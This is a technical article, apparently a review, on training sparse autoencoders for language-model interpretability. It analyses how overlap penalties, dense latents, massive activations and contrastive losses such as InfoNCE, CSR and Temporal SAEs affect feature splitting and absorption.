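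### Limits set by reconstruction and dictionary size

Reconstruction error cannot tell the correct code from the absorbed one, and since both use two latents, a tight dictionary doesn't help either.

Reconstruction imposes one condition on splitting. An encoder computes the code from the activation vector, so it can only separate inputs whose vectors differ. In the example, all inputs with just the parent have the same vector, so no encoder could divide them among five latents. In a language model, a general feature occurs alongside many others, such as capitalisation, topic or position, and an encoder can use any of them to split it. The resulting parts may even look sensible to someone reading examples.

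The other restraint is that every extra part takes up a latent. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as allocating a fixed number of latents to features. Suppose each feature is either absent or present with strength 1. A feature without a latent then causes an error of 1 whenever it occurs. Its first latent removes that error but adds a small sparsity penalty, and a second latent gives no further improvement. The best dictionary of N latents therefore assigns one latent to each of the N most common features.

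Adding plain overlap with weight μ to this model changes the result. Splitting the parent latent in two now lowers the loss by μ × 0.0625/2, or about 0.031μ. Using the extra latent for an uncovered feature that occurs on 0.05% of inputs lowers the loss by about 0.0005, ignoring the ordinary sparsity penalty. Splitting therefore lowers the loss more once μ exceeds 0.016. At that weight, the overlap penalty adds only 0.008 to the loss each time the parent latent fires, compared with an error of 1 for leaving its feature out, so a penalty strong enough to split a latent can be far too weak to silence it.

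Each further split saves less, however. Going from m parts to m + 1 saves μ × 0.0625/(m(m + 1)), so at μ = 0.1 the parent would get four latents before the next one was better used on the rare feature. If feature frequencies fall off with rank as they do in Michaud and colleagues' simulation, splits take up a smaller share of the dictionary as it grows. A limited dictionary therefore reduces splitting but doesn't prevent it, and the most common features split first.

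Splitting can also lower the usual loss without an overlap penalty. A feature manifold is a feature with several dimensions, such as a position on a circle. When Michaud and colleagues trained L1-penalised SAEs on points from a circle, the loss kept falling slightly as dozens of latents covered ever smaller arcs. In a simulated dictionary of 100 million latents, a single very common manifold left room for only 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave like this. When the feature's strength varied as well as its position, their SAEs did not divide the toy manifolds, and the loss levelled off early.

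### A penalty on squared firing rates in practice

In a collection of research notes from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs on a language model with a close relative of the plain overlap penalty, though they described it differently. They wanted to remove latents that fire on more than about 10% of tokens. *Jumping Ahead* (2024), which introduced JumpReLU SAEs, reports that such latents tend to be less interpretable and make up under 0.06% of an SAE with 131,000 latents. These few latents can dominate an overlap penalty. Seventy latents that each fire on 10% of tokens add 0.7 to the expected overlap, while an entire balanced dictionary of 131,000 latents has an overlap of 0.08 at k = 100.

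Because L0 leaves the spread of firing rates free, the group adds a term in the squared rates, so that the penalty has the form

Σ (r_a + r_a²/f)

The constant f is the firing rate above which the squared term exceeds the linear one. With f = 10%, a latent that fires on 1% of tokens contributes 0.011, and one that fires on 50% contributes 3.

If the rates come from a batch of B inputs, the squared term is an overlap penalty in all but name:

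Σ r_a² = (Σ z_i · z_j + Σ L0 of each input)/B²

where the sum of dot products runs over all pairs of different inputs. In the batch of three inputs from the previous section, for example, both sides are 11/9. Apart from the small L0 term, this is Bakaraju and Konda's One-Vs-Rest loss applied to on/off codes. It is also cheap to compute this way, because it needs one average per latent instead of a comparison for every pair of inputs.

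Smith and colleagues considered using the squared term alone but rejected it because, at a fixed average, it minimises the variance of the firing rates (the same variance as in the derivation above) and would remove the rarest latents along with the most frequent ones. Keeping the ordinary L0 term leaves rare latents under roughly their usual pressure.

In SAEs of 131,000 latents trained on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, adding the squared term largely eliminated the high-frequency latents and had little visible effect on the rest of the frequency distribution. Reconstruction at a given L0 was slightly worse than with the standard JumpReLU penalty but still compared well with TopK.

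The measured effect on interpretability depends on how the automated scores are averaged. There was no clear pattern when every latent counted equally, but weighting each latent by its firing rate tended to favour the new penalty over standard JumpReLU. The group prefers the weighted score because, in an extreme case, a useless SAE could score very well under equal averaging if a handful of dense latents reconstructed everything and thousands of others each fired on one particular pair of words.

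The group concedes that the penalty may simply split each frequent latent into several rarer ones that are no easier to interpret, which the weighted score would not reveal. It did not test for this or report any measurements of absorption. A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the notes that describes the experiment, objected that frequent latents might be the basis of a genuinely dense subspace. In that case, splitting them would raise interpretability scores while moving the SAE further from the model's features. One of the researchers replied that something like this was quite plausible.

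### Latents that fire often for good reason

The objection has some experimental support. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* tests whether dense latents come from the training procedure or from the activations. The researchers trained a TopK SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what remained. As a control, they trained another SAE after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents. They ran both versions with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

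The SAE trained without the dense subspace learned almost no dense latents, while the control learned many more. The number of dense latents settled early in training, so longer training would not have removed them. The control makes it unlikely that removing an arbitrary set of directions would have the same effect, so something in the activations does cause dense latents.

Many dense latents come in antipodal pairs, meaning that their directions are nearly opposite. Since a latent's activation cannot be negative, an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. If such a quantity is present on every token and positive on half of them, each latent in the pair fires on 50% of tokens. The pair then adds 0.5 to the expected overlap, more than three times the minimum for a whole dictionary of 65,536 latents at k = 100. An overlap penalty would give the SAE a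 strong incentive to represent this quantity differently.

The paper sorts dense latents in Gemma 2 2B into six kinds:

| Kind | What the latents track | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or context | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 in size; sentence and paragraph latents appear mainly before layer 10 |
| Context-binding | The idea currently under discussion, which differs from text to text | Adding the latent's direction shifts the model's continuation towards that idea |
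| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on which token comes next | 40% of the dense latents in layer 25; removing some of these directions changes how spread out the predictions are |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | 21 latents in layer 25, about 20% of the dense ones there |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to function words | For many dense latents in early layers, word class predicts firing with an AUC of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect |
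| PCA | The direction in which activations vary most | One antipodal pair has a cosine above 0.75 with this direction |

Unrelated texts share features such as position and word class, so an SAE should represent these features with the same latents in every text. The alphabet latents illustrate how a penalty might favor narrower latents instead. A latent linked to next tokens that start with R fires on 16% of tokens, while a narrower one linked to next tokens that start with "br" fires on 0.6% and contributes several hundred times less to plain overlap.

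The context-binding latents are harder to judge. One pair in layer 12 seemed to distinguish casino facts from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. To test such pairs, the researchers steered the model towards one latent or the other and used a second language model to judge which latent's examples the continuation resembled. It rated 2% to 5% of continuations unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. One explanation is that the model uses these directions to store whatever the current topic is, in which case it is correct for different topics to share them. The researchers acknowledge that the latents could also represent some general property that nobody has yet described. Judged only by the texts that activate it, such a latent looks just like the polysemantic latents that an overlap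 penalty is meant to remove.

The paper's title overstates its evidence. The researchers explain less than half of the dense latents they found and suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse features. The retraining experiment also concerns a subspace, not individual latents. A workshop paper with a nearly identical title, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that training from a different random initialisation produces the same subspace but different latents within it. A dense subspace can therefore be real even if the latents that span it are arbitrary.

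Together with Smith and colleagues' experiment, this makes splitting the more likely outcome of a penalty on frequent latents. If the dense directions are part of the activations, an SAE that stops representing them should reconstruct much less accurately. The squared term reduced accuracy only slightly, which suggests that rarer latents took over the same directions. This is an inference, because the two groups studied different models and layers.

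### The complication of massive activations

Some language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates on a few tokens, often the first token of a text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on ten models and found that the first principal component accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. One latent aligned with that direction could reconstruct it, but TopK SAEs usually build it from 38 to 106 partially aligned latents, which Delisle and Tan call tiles. The parts of the tiles that point in other directions cancel out.

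The choice of tiles is arbitrary, since only 0% to 2.6% of them had a counterpart in an SAE trained from another random seed. In GPT-2, of the 50 latents whose removal most damaged the model's predictions, an average of 47 had no counterpart in another run. This damage is also a misleading measure of a latent's importance. In the four models tested, removing only the part of a latent's contribution outside the principal component caused 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole contribution, probably because it disrupted the cancellation.

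Frequent latents may therefore not be features, even if the direction they reconstruct is real and removing them from the reconstruction does harm. The evidence on dense latents still holds reasonably well, because it comes mostly from Gemma 2 2B, where the problem is mild. In that model, 87% of the 50 most important latents recurred in another run, and the SAE contained two latents closely aligned with the principal component, which fits the antipodal pair described above. But the six kinds of dense latent may not carry over to models such as Qwen-2.5-7B, where the principal component accounts for 99.9% of the variance. Tiles are also not necessarily dense, since in Llama-3.1-8B they fire almost only on the first token.

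Delisle and Tan describe two remedies, neither of which compares inputs. One is to remove the principal component before training and add it back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 latents that recur across runs from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The other is to add a small L1 penalty to TopK. In GPT-2, this raised the share from 6.4% to 94.9% and changed sparsity and reconstruction error by less than 1%. The L1 penalty works because a partially aligned latent has to fire more strongly to contribute the same amount.

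An overlap penalty could favor splitting a component across many latents over representing it with one. Suppose the component has strength S on two inputs. A single aligned latent gives their codes a dot product of S². If m latents, or tiles, share the component equally, each with a squared cosine of a to it, every tile fires at S/(m√a) and the dot product is S²/(ma). With 64 tiles and a = 0.1, which is within the range that Delisle and Tan observed, the overlap is less than a sixth of the single latent's, although the L1 norm is about three times as large. A penalty that counts shared latents instead of multiplying their strengths would favor the single latent, since the two inputs would share one latent instead of 64.

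## What happens when every other input in the batch counts as a negative?

A contrastive loss compares similarities instead of penalising them outright. It is lower when an input's code is more similar to the code of one chosen partner, the positive, than to the codes of other inputs, the negatives. InfoNCE, a widely used version that Aaron van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2018, usually treats the rest of the batch as negatives, so nobody has to decide which inputs are unrelated.

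### The InfoNCE loss

For an input with code z_i, InfoNCE works in four steps:

1. Take the dot product of z_i with the positive's code and with each negative's code.
2. Exponentiate each dot product.
3. Divide the positive's value by the sum of all the values.
4. Take the negative logarithm of the result.

In one formula, with z_i⁺ for the positive's code, the loss on input i is

−log [exp(z_i · z_i⁺) / (exp(z_i · z_i⁺) + Σ exp(z_i · z_j))], summed over the negatives j

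The fraction is the probability that a classifier would give to the positive when choosing among it and the negatives. With three negatives and equal dot products, the probability is 1/4 and the loss is log 4, or 1.39. The loss approaches zero as the positive's dot product increasingly exceeds those of the negatives.

For image models, the positive pair is usually the two distorted views described earlier. Many versions of InfoNCE divide each vector by its length and each dot product by a constant called the temperature, which sets how much a given difference in similarity affects the loss.

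### Contrastive Sparse Representation

*Beyond Matryoshka* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) added InfoNCE to a TopK SAE to make search faster, not for interpretability. Search systems compare embeddings of whole images or texts, and each embedding often has thousands of numbers. The paper's method, Contrastive Sparse Representation (CSR), trains an SAE on embeddings from a frozen model and uses the sparse code as the new embedding. Its main competitor is Matryoshka representation learning (MRL), which trains a model so that the first few coordinates of its embedding also work alone.

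The full training objective is

L(k) + L(4k)/8 + β L_aux + γ L_con

- L(k) is the squared reconstruction error with k active latents.
- L(4k) is the same error with four times as many, which helps one SAE work at several sparsity levels.
- L_aux asks dead latents to reconstruct whatever error remains, so that they receive a training signal.
- L_con is the contrastive term.

The first three terms come from Gao and colleagues. The weight γ is 1 by default, but the main ImageNet runs use 0.1.

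In the printed contrastive term, the positive for each input is the input itself. Its dot product is then the squared length of its own code, and the loss simplifies to

log(1 + Σ exp(z_i · z_j − ‖z_i‖²)), summed over j ≠ i

When every other input in the batch counts as a negative, the contrastive term has no second input to pull closer to input i, so it can fall only if the margin ‖z_i‖² − z_i · z_j grows. For on/off codes, this margin is the number of latents that fire on input i but not on input j. A latent that fires on every input adds 1 to both ‖z_i‖² and z_i · z_j and cancels out, whereas an overlap penalty would count it in full.

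The experiments do not all follow the printed formula, which treats each input as its own positive. For text classification and clustering, Wen and colleagues used inputs of the same class as positives. *CSRv2* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a successor from largely the same group, reprints the formula but describes the original method's positives as image crops. The choice of positives matters a great deal because crops and labels both supply information about which inputs belong together.

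### Longer codes instead of less sharing

Suppose a batch has four inputs, and each input activates four latents at strength 1. Two of those latents fire on every input in the batch, and the other two fire only on that input. Every code then has a squared length of 4 and an overlap of 2 with every other code.

| Codes | Squared length | Overlap | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of four latents shared | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.34 |
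| No latents shared | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.05 |
| Two of four shared, all strengths multiplied by √2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0.05 |

The loss is log(1 + 3e^(−margin)) in each row. The third code shares as many latents as the first, but its loss is as low as if it shared none. Increasing the strengths of the latents can therefore lower the loss as much as sharing fewer of them.

TopK does not prevent this, because it limits how many latents fire and not how strongly. The reconstruction error does, as long as the decoder cannot shrink to compensate. CSR ties the encoder and decoder to one matrix, so scaling up that matrix lengthens both the codes and the decoder directions, and the reconstruction overshoots.

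Inflating the latent strengths somewhat can still lower the total loss. Suppose that the decoder directions are perpendicular unit vectors and that the first code reconstructs its inputs exactly. Multiplying all strengths by s then adds a squared error of 4(s − 1)², which is tiny when s is close to 1, while the contrastive loss falls as soon as s rises above 1. At γ = 1, the total loss is lowest when the strengths are about 11% too large, which reduces the contrastive loss from 0.34 to 0.23. At γ = 0.1, it is lowest when they are about 1% too large. An L1 penalty would reduce the inflation further, and dividing each code by its length would stop inflation from lowering the contrastive loss.

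The printed formula has no temperature, so the scale of the codes also affects which pairs the loss acts on. When codes have small norms, the exponentials are nearly linear, and the loss is roughly a constant plus the average overlap minus the squared norm, which is the plain overlap penalty with a reward for larger codes. When codes have large norms, only the closest negatives matter. If an input has an overlap of 3 with one negative and 1 with another, InfoNCE pushes about 7.4 times as hard against the first, while a squared overlap penalty pushes three times as hard. The closest negatives are also the inputs most likely to share features for good reason.

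The margin needed for a low loss also depends on batch size. With 4,096 inputs, as in the main ImageNet runs, the loss reaches 0.05 at a margin of about 11 instead of 4. If latents are either on or off and each input activates 32, an input could share 20 of them with every other input and still have a loss below 0.05.

### The parent and its child

The self-paired loss favours absorption, and the margins make the reason visible:

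| Input | Negative | Margin in the correct code | Margin in the absorbed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only | Neither feature | 1 | 1 |
| Parent only | Parent and child | 0 | 1 |
| Parent and child | Neither feature | 2 | 2 |
| Parent and child | Parent only | 1 | 2 |

In the correct code, every latent active on an input with only the parent is also active on an input with both features. When the second input serves as a negative for the first, it scores as high as the positive, so the margin is zero. This happens in any accurate code for a hierarchy, because the general case activates a subset of the latents that the specific case activates. Absorption removes the shared latent, which widens the margin for both kinds of input. With the frequencies of the running example and a large batch, the average loss is about 0.024 lower for the absorbed code than for the correct one.

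Splitting lowers the loss more when every other input in the batch counts as a negative. The five-way split of the parent latent from the previous section lowers it by about 0.069. Exact duplicates do not lower this loss, although the overlap penalty rewards them. Two copies of the parent latent at half strength give a squared length of 0.5 instead of 1, which narrows the margin.

### The theorem that CSR cites

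Wen and colleagues support the contrastive term with a theorem from *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). In their summary, the solution is unique "under mild conditions" and the resulting features are "identifiable and disentangled". Ordinary contrastive losses such as InfoNCE depend only on dot products, which don't change when all the embeddings are rotated together, so there is no reason to expect any single coordinate to be meaningful. To fix this, Wang, Zhang and colleagues require the entries to be non-negative, which rules out most rotations.

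The proof concerns a different loss from InfoNCE, the spectral contrastive loss:

−2 E[z · z⁺] + E[(z · z⁻)²]

Its second term is the squared overlap penalty of the previous section, and its first term rewards similarity within positive pairs. The theorem makes two assumptions about the data:

- Inputs belong to m latent classes, and the two members of a positive pair are independent draws from the same class.
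- Every class has at least one input that belongs to it alone.

The code must also have at least as many latents as there are classes. The best code then has one latent per class. On input x, the latent for class c has activation P(c|x)/√P(c), the probability that x belongs to class c divided by the square root of the class's frequency.

The proof rewrites the loss as a matrix factorisation, in which the dot products of the codes must reproduce a matrix recording how often any two inputs form a positive pair. The code above does so exactly, and any other exact solution must be a rotation or reflection of it. If an input belongs to a single class, its code has one non-zero entry, so its transformed code can be non-negative only if a whole row of the transformation is non-negative. With one such input for every class, the entire transformation must be non-negative, and a non-negative rotation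 or reflection can only reorder the latents.

"Identifiable" here means that any two best solutions are the same up to the order and scale of their latents. Wang and colleagues treat disentanglement, in which each latent tracks one class, as a consequence of identifiability. The positive pairs define these classes, which need not be features that a language model represents.

### Whether the pairs fit the theorem

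| Positive pair | Classes for which the first assumption holds | What the best code then represents |
|---|---|---|
| An input and itself | One class per input | The identity of each input |
| Two crops of one image | One class per image, or per group of images with interchangeable crops | Images or narrow visual categories |
| Two inputs with the same label | One class per label | The labels |

Pairing each input with itself meets the assumptions only in a degenerate way, because the guaranteed solution is a lookup table with one latent per input. This resembles the infinitely wide SAE that Gao and colleagues warn about. CSR's ImageNet model has 8,192 latents for 1.28 million training images, too few to reach that solution, so the guarantee does not apply.

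With fewer latents than inputs, the self-paired spectral loss has many equally good solutions. For example, with four equally common inputs and two latents, the loss is −2 if inputs 1 and 2 share one latent and inputs 3 and 4 share the other, all at strength √2. It is also −2 if 1 is grouped with 3 and 2 with 4 at the same strength, or if input 1 has its own latent at strength 2 and the other three share a latent at strength √(4/3). In general, every division of the inputs into as many groups as there are latents reaches the minimum with suitable strengths, whether or not the grouped inputs have anything in common. In CSR, any preference for meaningful groups must therefore come from the reconstruction terms, the encoder's limits or better positives.

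The second assumption excludes the hierarchy that causes absorption. In the running example, no input has the child without the parent, so no input belongs to the child alone. The assumption holds if the classes are "neither", "parent only" and "parent and child". But the best code then has a separate latent for each class and divides inputs between the parent and child latents just as the absorbed code does, so the theorem doesn't protect against absorption even when its conditions hold.

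Wang and colleagues checked the second assumption indirectly on CIFAR-10. About 70% of examples had fewer than 20 active dimensions, and the sparsest 16 examples had two. They consider the assumption approximately true, though it requires examples with only one active dimension. When they used images with the same label as positives, activity concentrated in about ten dimensions, matching the ten labels. This supports the theorem where its classes are known and confirms how much the outcome depends on the pairing.

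Other theory makes similar assumptions about the pairs. *Towards a Unified Framework of Contrastive Learning for Disentangled Representations* (2023) gives conditions under which several contrastive losses recover the factors behind the data up to an affine map (a linear map plus a shift), and further conditions under which they recover each factor separately. It assumes that we roughly know how the factors of two paired inputs relate. An input paired with itself provides no variation from which to learn this relationship.

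### Evidence for non-negativity

Wang and colleagues compared ordinary and non-negative versions of SimCLR on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. They used a disentanglement score that estimates how much information each dimension carries about the input beyond what the other dimensions carry. The non-negative version raised the score from 0.69 to 3.87 for the top 100 dimensions, but only from 0.47 to 0.48 over all dimensions. On dSprites, an artificial dataset with known factors, it raised a different disentanglement score from 0.037 to 0.065. The images that most activated each dimension also belonged to the same class more often in the non-negative version.

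These comparisons change the sign constraint and keep the contrastive loss. CSR adds a contrastive loss to an SAE, whose codes are already non-negative. The comparisons are therefore good evidence for adding ReLU to a contrastive model, but they provide little evidence about whether to add a contrastive loss to an SAE.

### CSR against a plain SAE

The most direct evidence of the contrastive term's effect comes from Wen and colleagues, who report results for the same kind of SAE without it. Their ImageNet SAE took 2,048-dimensional embeddings from ResNet-50, an image network. Their text SAE had 16,384 latents and took 4,096-dimensional embeddings from NV-Embed-V2, an embedding model built on a language model. A third set of SAEs used shared latents for images and captions.

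| Test | Active latents | SAE | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, nearest neighbour | 8 | 67.1 | 67.8 |
| ImageNet, nearest neighbour | 32 | 68.9 | 70.2 |
| ImageNet, nearest neighbour | 256 | 70.4 | 71.3 |
| ImageNet, linear classifier | 8 | 73.5 | 73.6 |
| ImageNet, linear classifier | 32 | 75.3 | 75.4 |
| ImageNet, linear classifier | 256 | 76.3 | 76.3 |
| Text classification, mean of three datasets | 32 | 83.6 | 86.5 |
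| Text clustering, mean of three datasets | 32 | 52.8 | 55.2 |
| Text retrieval, mean of three datasets | 32 | 50.1 | 55.6 |
| MS COCO, finding captions for images | 64 | 56.3 | 62.8 |
| MS COCO, finding captions for images | 256 | 71.2 | 71.4 |

The ImageNet figures are accuracies. The nearest-neighbour test gives each image the label of the training image with the closest code, so it depends on distances between codes. The contrastive term raises this accuracy by about one point up to 256 active latents, with no clear effect beyond that. It improves the accuracy of a linear classifier, which can reweight the latents, by at most 0.3 points. The term seems to rearrange distances more than it adds information about the class. The full 2,048-dimensional embedding scores 71.2 on the nearest-neighbour test, and MRL with eight coordinates scores 62.2, so the plain SAE already provides most of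 CSR's advantage over MRL at that size.

The gains on text are larger, but they can't be attributed solely to pushing different inputs apart. In classification and clustering, the contrastive term used class labels, which the plain SAE did not, and its weight was ten times as high as in the ImageNet runs. Wen and colleagues also found that CSR outperformed the MRL models on text datasets absent from training, but that comparison supports sparse embeddings in general more than the contrastive term.

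CSR also had fewer dead latents than the plain SAE on ImageNet, especially at 8 to 32 active latents, even when both used the auxiliary loss and the 4k term. Wen and colleagues take this as support for the theorem because, they argue, the contrastive term makes latents more orthogonal and disentangled. A simpler explanation is that activating an unused latent is an easy way to tell two inputs apart. By the argument about groups above, the latent could separate them without having a coherent meaning. The benefit did not extend to very sparse codes for images and captions, where many latents still died.

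### Very sparse codes and better positives

CSRv2 addresses CSR's failure with only two or four active latents, where Guo and colleagues found that 70% to 90% of latents were dead on ImageNet. TopK passes a gradient only to the active latents, so a latent that stops activating has little chance of becoming active again. CSRv2 therefore starts training with 64 active latents and gradually reduces the number over the first 70% of training. It also replaces CSR's positives with labelled ones, such as two texts of the same class or a query and a document that answers it, and fine-tunes the embedding model itself.

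They measured each change with e5-Mistral-7B, another language-model embedder. The scores below are averages over six kinds of text task:

| Training | 64 active latents | 4 active latents | 2 active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSR | 66.7 | 52.9 | 44.2 |
| With gradual reduction | 67.4 | 54.6 | 45.3 |
| With labelled positives | 67.3 | 56.4 | 49.1 |
| With both | 67.6 | 58.6 | 53.3 |
| With both and fine-tuning | 68.1 | 61.0 | 58.3 |

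Labelled positives add almost five points with two active latents and less than one with 64. This suggests that the choice of which similarities to preserve matters more when a code has only two active latents. Every row in the comparison includes a contrastive term, so it measures the benefit of better positives, not of contrast itself. With the first two remedies, the share of dead latents fell to about 20% at two active latents. At one active latent, where the task amounts to clustering the inputs, many latents still died and performance dropped sharply.

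### What the latents respond to

These scores measure how useful a code is for retrieval or classification. A code can score well even if its latents split concepts arbitrarily, as long as similar inputs get similar codes. Neither CSR paper measures absorption or counts how many latents share a feature.

Guo and colleagues report a small qualitative study on IMDb film reviews. With two active latents, the original CSR split the reviews into many small clusters, often tied to phrases such as "I really like" or "fail to". Reviews containing "strong", which can be praise or criticism, were scattered across several clusters. This looks like feature splitting, which the self-paired loss rewards, but having so few active latents could also cause it, and the study has no plain SAE for comparison.

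In CSRv2, individual latents responded consistently to words such as "awful" and "fantastic". To describe the latents more systematically, Guo and colleagues collected the ten passages that most activated each one and had a language model, Qwen-7B-Chat, summarise what the passages had in common. With 64 active latents, some latents responded mainly to neutral words such as "I" and "today". With two active latents, each latent matched either positive or negative sentiment. However, the training pairs were based on sentiment labels, which would produce this result anyway. Guo and colleagues also did not test the summaries on new passages, as an automated interpretability score would require.

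## Which inputs should be allowed to share latents?

Two randomly chosen texts may share a property, such as being in French, being about medicine or containing a plural noun. A correct latent for that property fires on both, but a loss that treats every other input as a negative pushes their codes apart. Such a pair is called a false negative.

If 10% of tokens come from French text, each French token in a batch of 4,096 has about 410 false negatives from the French feature alone. InfoNCE also weights these pairs most heavily because their codes are similar. With cosine similarity and a temperature of 0.1, a negative with a similarity of 0.5 gets about 148 times the weight of one with zero similarity.

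Removing the false negatives would require knowing which features each pair of inputs shares, which is what the SAE is meant to discover. Several recent methods leave most false negatives in the batch and instead choose positive pairs that probably share particular features. The loss falls when the inputs in a positive pair share latents, and this effect can outweigh the pressure from false negatives. The choice of pairs therefore determines which features are protected from that pressure.

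### Neighbouring tokens as positives

Neighbouring tokens can serve as pairs without any labelling. In a sentence about photosynthesis, every token belongs to a discussion of plant biology, while "plural noun" applies only to words such as "plants". Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, assume more generally that meaning stays nearly constant across neighbouring tokens while syntax changes from one token to the next. An ordinary SAE encodes each token separately, so representing the topic throughout a passage takes up one of its few active latents at every token. Other latents can displace the topic latent on some tokens, making it switch on and off within the passage.

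A Temporal SAE reserves the first 20% of its latents for high-level features and the other 80% for low-level ones. Its reconstruction loss is the sum of the error from the high-level latents alone and the error from all latents. The Matryoshka SAE of Bart Bussmann and colleagues uses the same nested arrangement, so it makes a good baseline.

The contrastive term acts only on the high-level latents. A batch contains N pairs, each made up of a token and the token before it. Let s_ij be the cosine similarity between the high-level code of the token in pair i and that of the preceding token in pair j. The term is

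−(1/N) Σ_i log [exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ij)] − (1/N) Σ_j log [exp(s_jj) / Σ_i exp(s_ij)]

The first half of the term is low when each token's code is closer to the code of its own predecessor than to those of the predecessors in other pairs. The second half compares each predecessor's code with the tokens' codes in the same way. Bhalla and colleagues shuffle the pairs so that each batch mixes many texts, and they give the term a weight of 1.

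CSR's loss, as printed, creates an incentive to inflate activations, which cosine similarity removes. The cosine formula also has no temperature. Since SAE codes are non-negative, their similarity lies between 0 and 1, and the most similar negative gets at most 2.7 times the weight of the least similar one. False negatives therefore matter much less than at a temperature of 0.1.

### A reward for persistence

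Bhalla and colleagues suggest a linear approximation to their loss as future work, and it makes the incentive easier to see. Apart from a constant, it is the average similarity over all pairs minus the average similarity of the positive pairs. Let u_a be the activation of latent a after dividing each code by its length. In a large batch, the approximation becomes

−Σ Cov(u_a on a token, u_a on the token before), summed over latents a

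Each latent lowers the loss to the extent that its activation on one token predicts its activation on the next. Without the division by code length, an on/off latent that fires on 10% of tokens, throughout French texts and nowhere else, contributes 0.01 − 0.10 = −0.09. One that fires on 10% of tokens independently of their neighbours contributes zero. A plain overlap penalty would be 0.01 for both. A latent that fires at the same strength on every token also contributes zero to this loss.

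Whether the loss rewards splitting a latent depends on how the tokens are divided. If two latents divide the French tokens at random, as a split between nouns and other words roughly would, their joint contribution is only −0.045, so the loss favours the single latent. But if one latent covers French law and the other French cooking, their joint contribution is −0.095, slightly better than the single latent's. The loss still rewards this split because of false negatives, which push texts on law and cooking apart.

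The parent and child example also depends on how long each feature lasts. The next table gives the difference in each half of the exact loss for a large batch, assuming both latents belong to the high-level group. A token with neither feature counts as having zero similarity to everything.

| Pattern in the text | Example | Code with the lower loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parent continues, the child occurs on isolated tokens | Medicine, and the word "aspirin" | Correct | 0.055 |
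| Both continue | Medicine, and cardiology | Absorbed | 0.016 |
| Neither continues | "Starts with S", and "short" | Absorbed | 0.002 |

In the first case, absorption would stop the medicine latent from firing on "aspirin" and reduce that token's similarity to its neighbours from 0.71 to zero. The contrastive term therefore discourages this form of absorption, while the overlap penalties and CSR's self-paired loss do not. The contrastive term does not discourage absorption when a topic has a lasting subtopic, and it barely affects features of single tokens.

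### What Temporal SAEs gain

Bhalla and colleagues trained their SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Each SAE had about 16,000 latents and a BatchTopK limit of 20 active latents per token. The Gemma results show little cost on the usual measures:

| Measure | Temporal SAE | Matryoshka SAE | BatchTopK SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
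| Share of latents active on test data | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Automated interpretability score | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Change between tokens, high-level latents | 0.10 | 0.15 | – |
| Change between tokens, low-level latents | 0.15 | 0.12 | – |
| Change between tokens, all latents | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The rows on change show each active latent's largest jump between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the model's activations. The high-level latents became steadier and the low-level latents less steady, while overall steadiness hardly changed, so the loss mainly sorted latents by how long they stay active. On Pythia, the interpretability score was 0.81, compared with 0.83 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.85 for the BatchTopK SAE. These gaps are small compared with the standard deviation across latents, which was about 0.16.

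To find out what the latents encode, the researchers trained probes on exam questions from MMLU, a multi-subject benchmark. The probes predicted the question's subject (semantics), which question a token came from (context) and the token's part of speech (syntax). Temporal SAEs clearly beat both baselines on semantics and context and lost little or nothing on syntax. The context result is the least surprising, since the loss directly trains tokens from one text to have similar codes. The separation was incomplete, because the high-level latents carried about as much syntactic information as the low-level ones, which carried it well on their own.

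Ablations on Pythia measured how design choices affect the accuracy of probes that use five latents. The figures are changes relative to the standard Temporal SAE:

| Change in training | Semantics | Context | Syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive drawn at random from fewer than 25 tokens back | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| 50% of latents high-level | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| 10% of latents high-level | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
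| Squared difference between neighbouring codes instead of contrast | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

Drawing positives from further back made the latents better at identifying the text and worse at syntax, which is direct evidence that the choice of positives affects what latents represent. The last row, which the paper labels "No Contrastive", keeps the positive pairs but drops the negatives, so it estimates only what the negatives add. Without negatives, an SAE can also lower the squared difference by making the high-level latents fire more weakly. The Matryoshka SAE, which has the same split but no temporal term, is the better comparison for estimating the effect of the whole term.

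In a steering test, the researchers increased one latent at a time in Gemma and had Llama-3.3-70B grade the generated text for coherence and for the presence of the latent's concept. Across 30 latents, Temporal SAEs gave a better trade-off between the two grades than the researchers' own Matryoshka SAE and a public one. Steering with the Temporal SAE's latent for medical case reports still produced a coherent case report at a strength where the Matryoshka SAE's latent produced repeated digits. But the text from each SAE was graded against that SAE's own concept descriptions, and the public SAE's descriptions were narrower, which may have lowered its scores. Steering also activates a latent on every token, which is similar to how the contrastive term trains high-level latents to behave.

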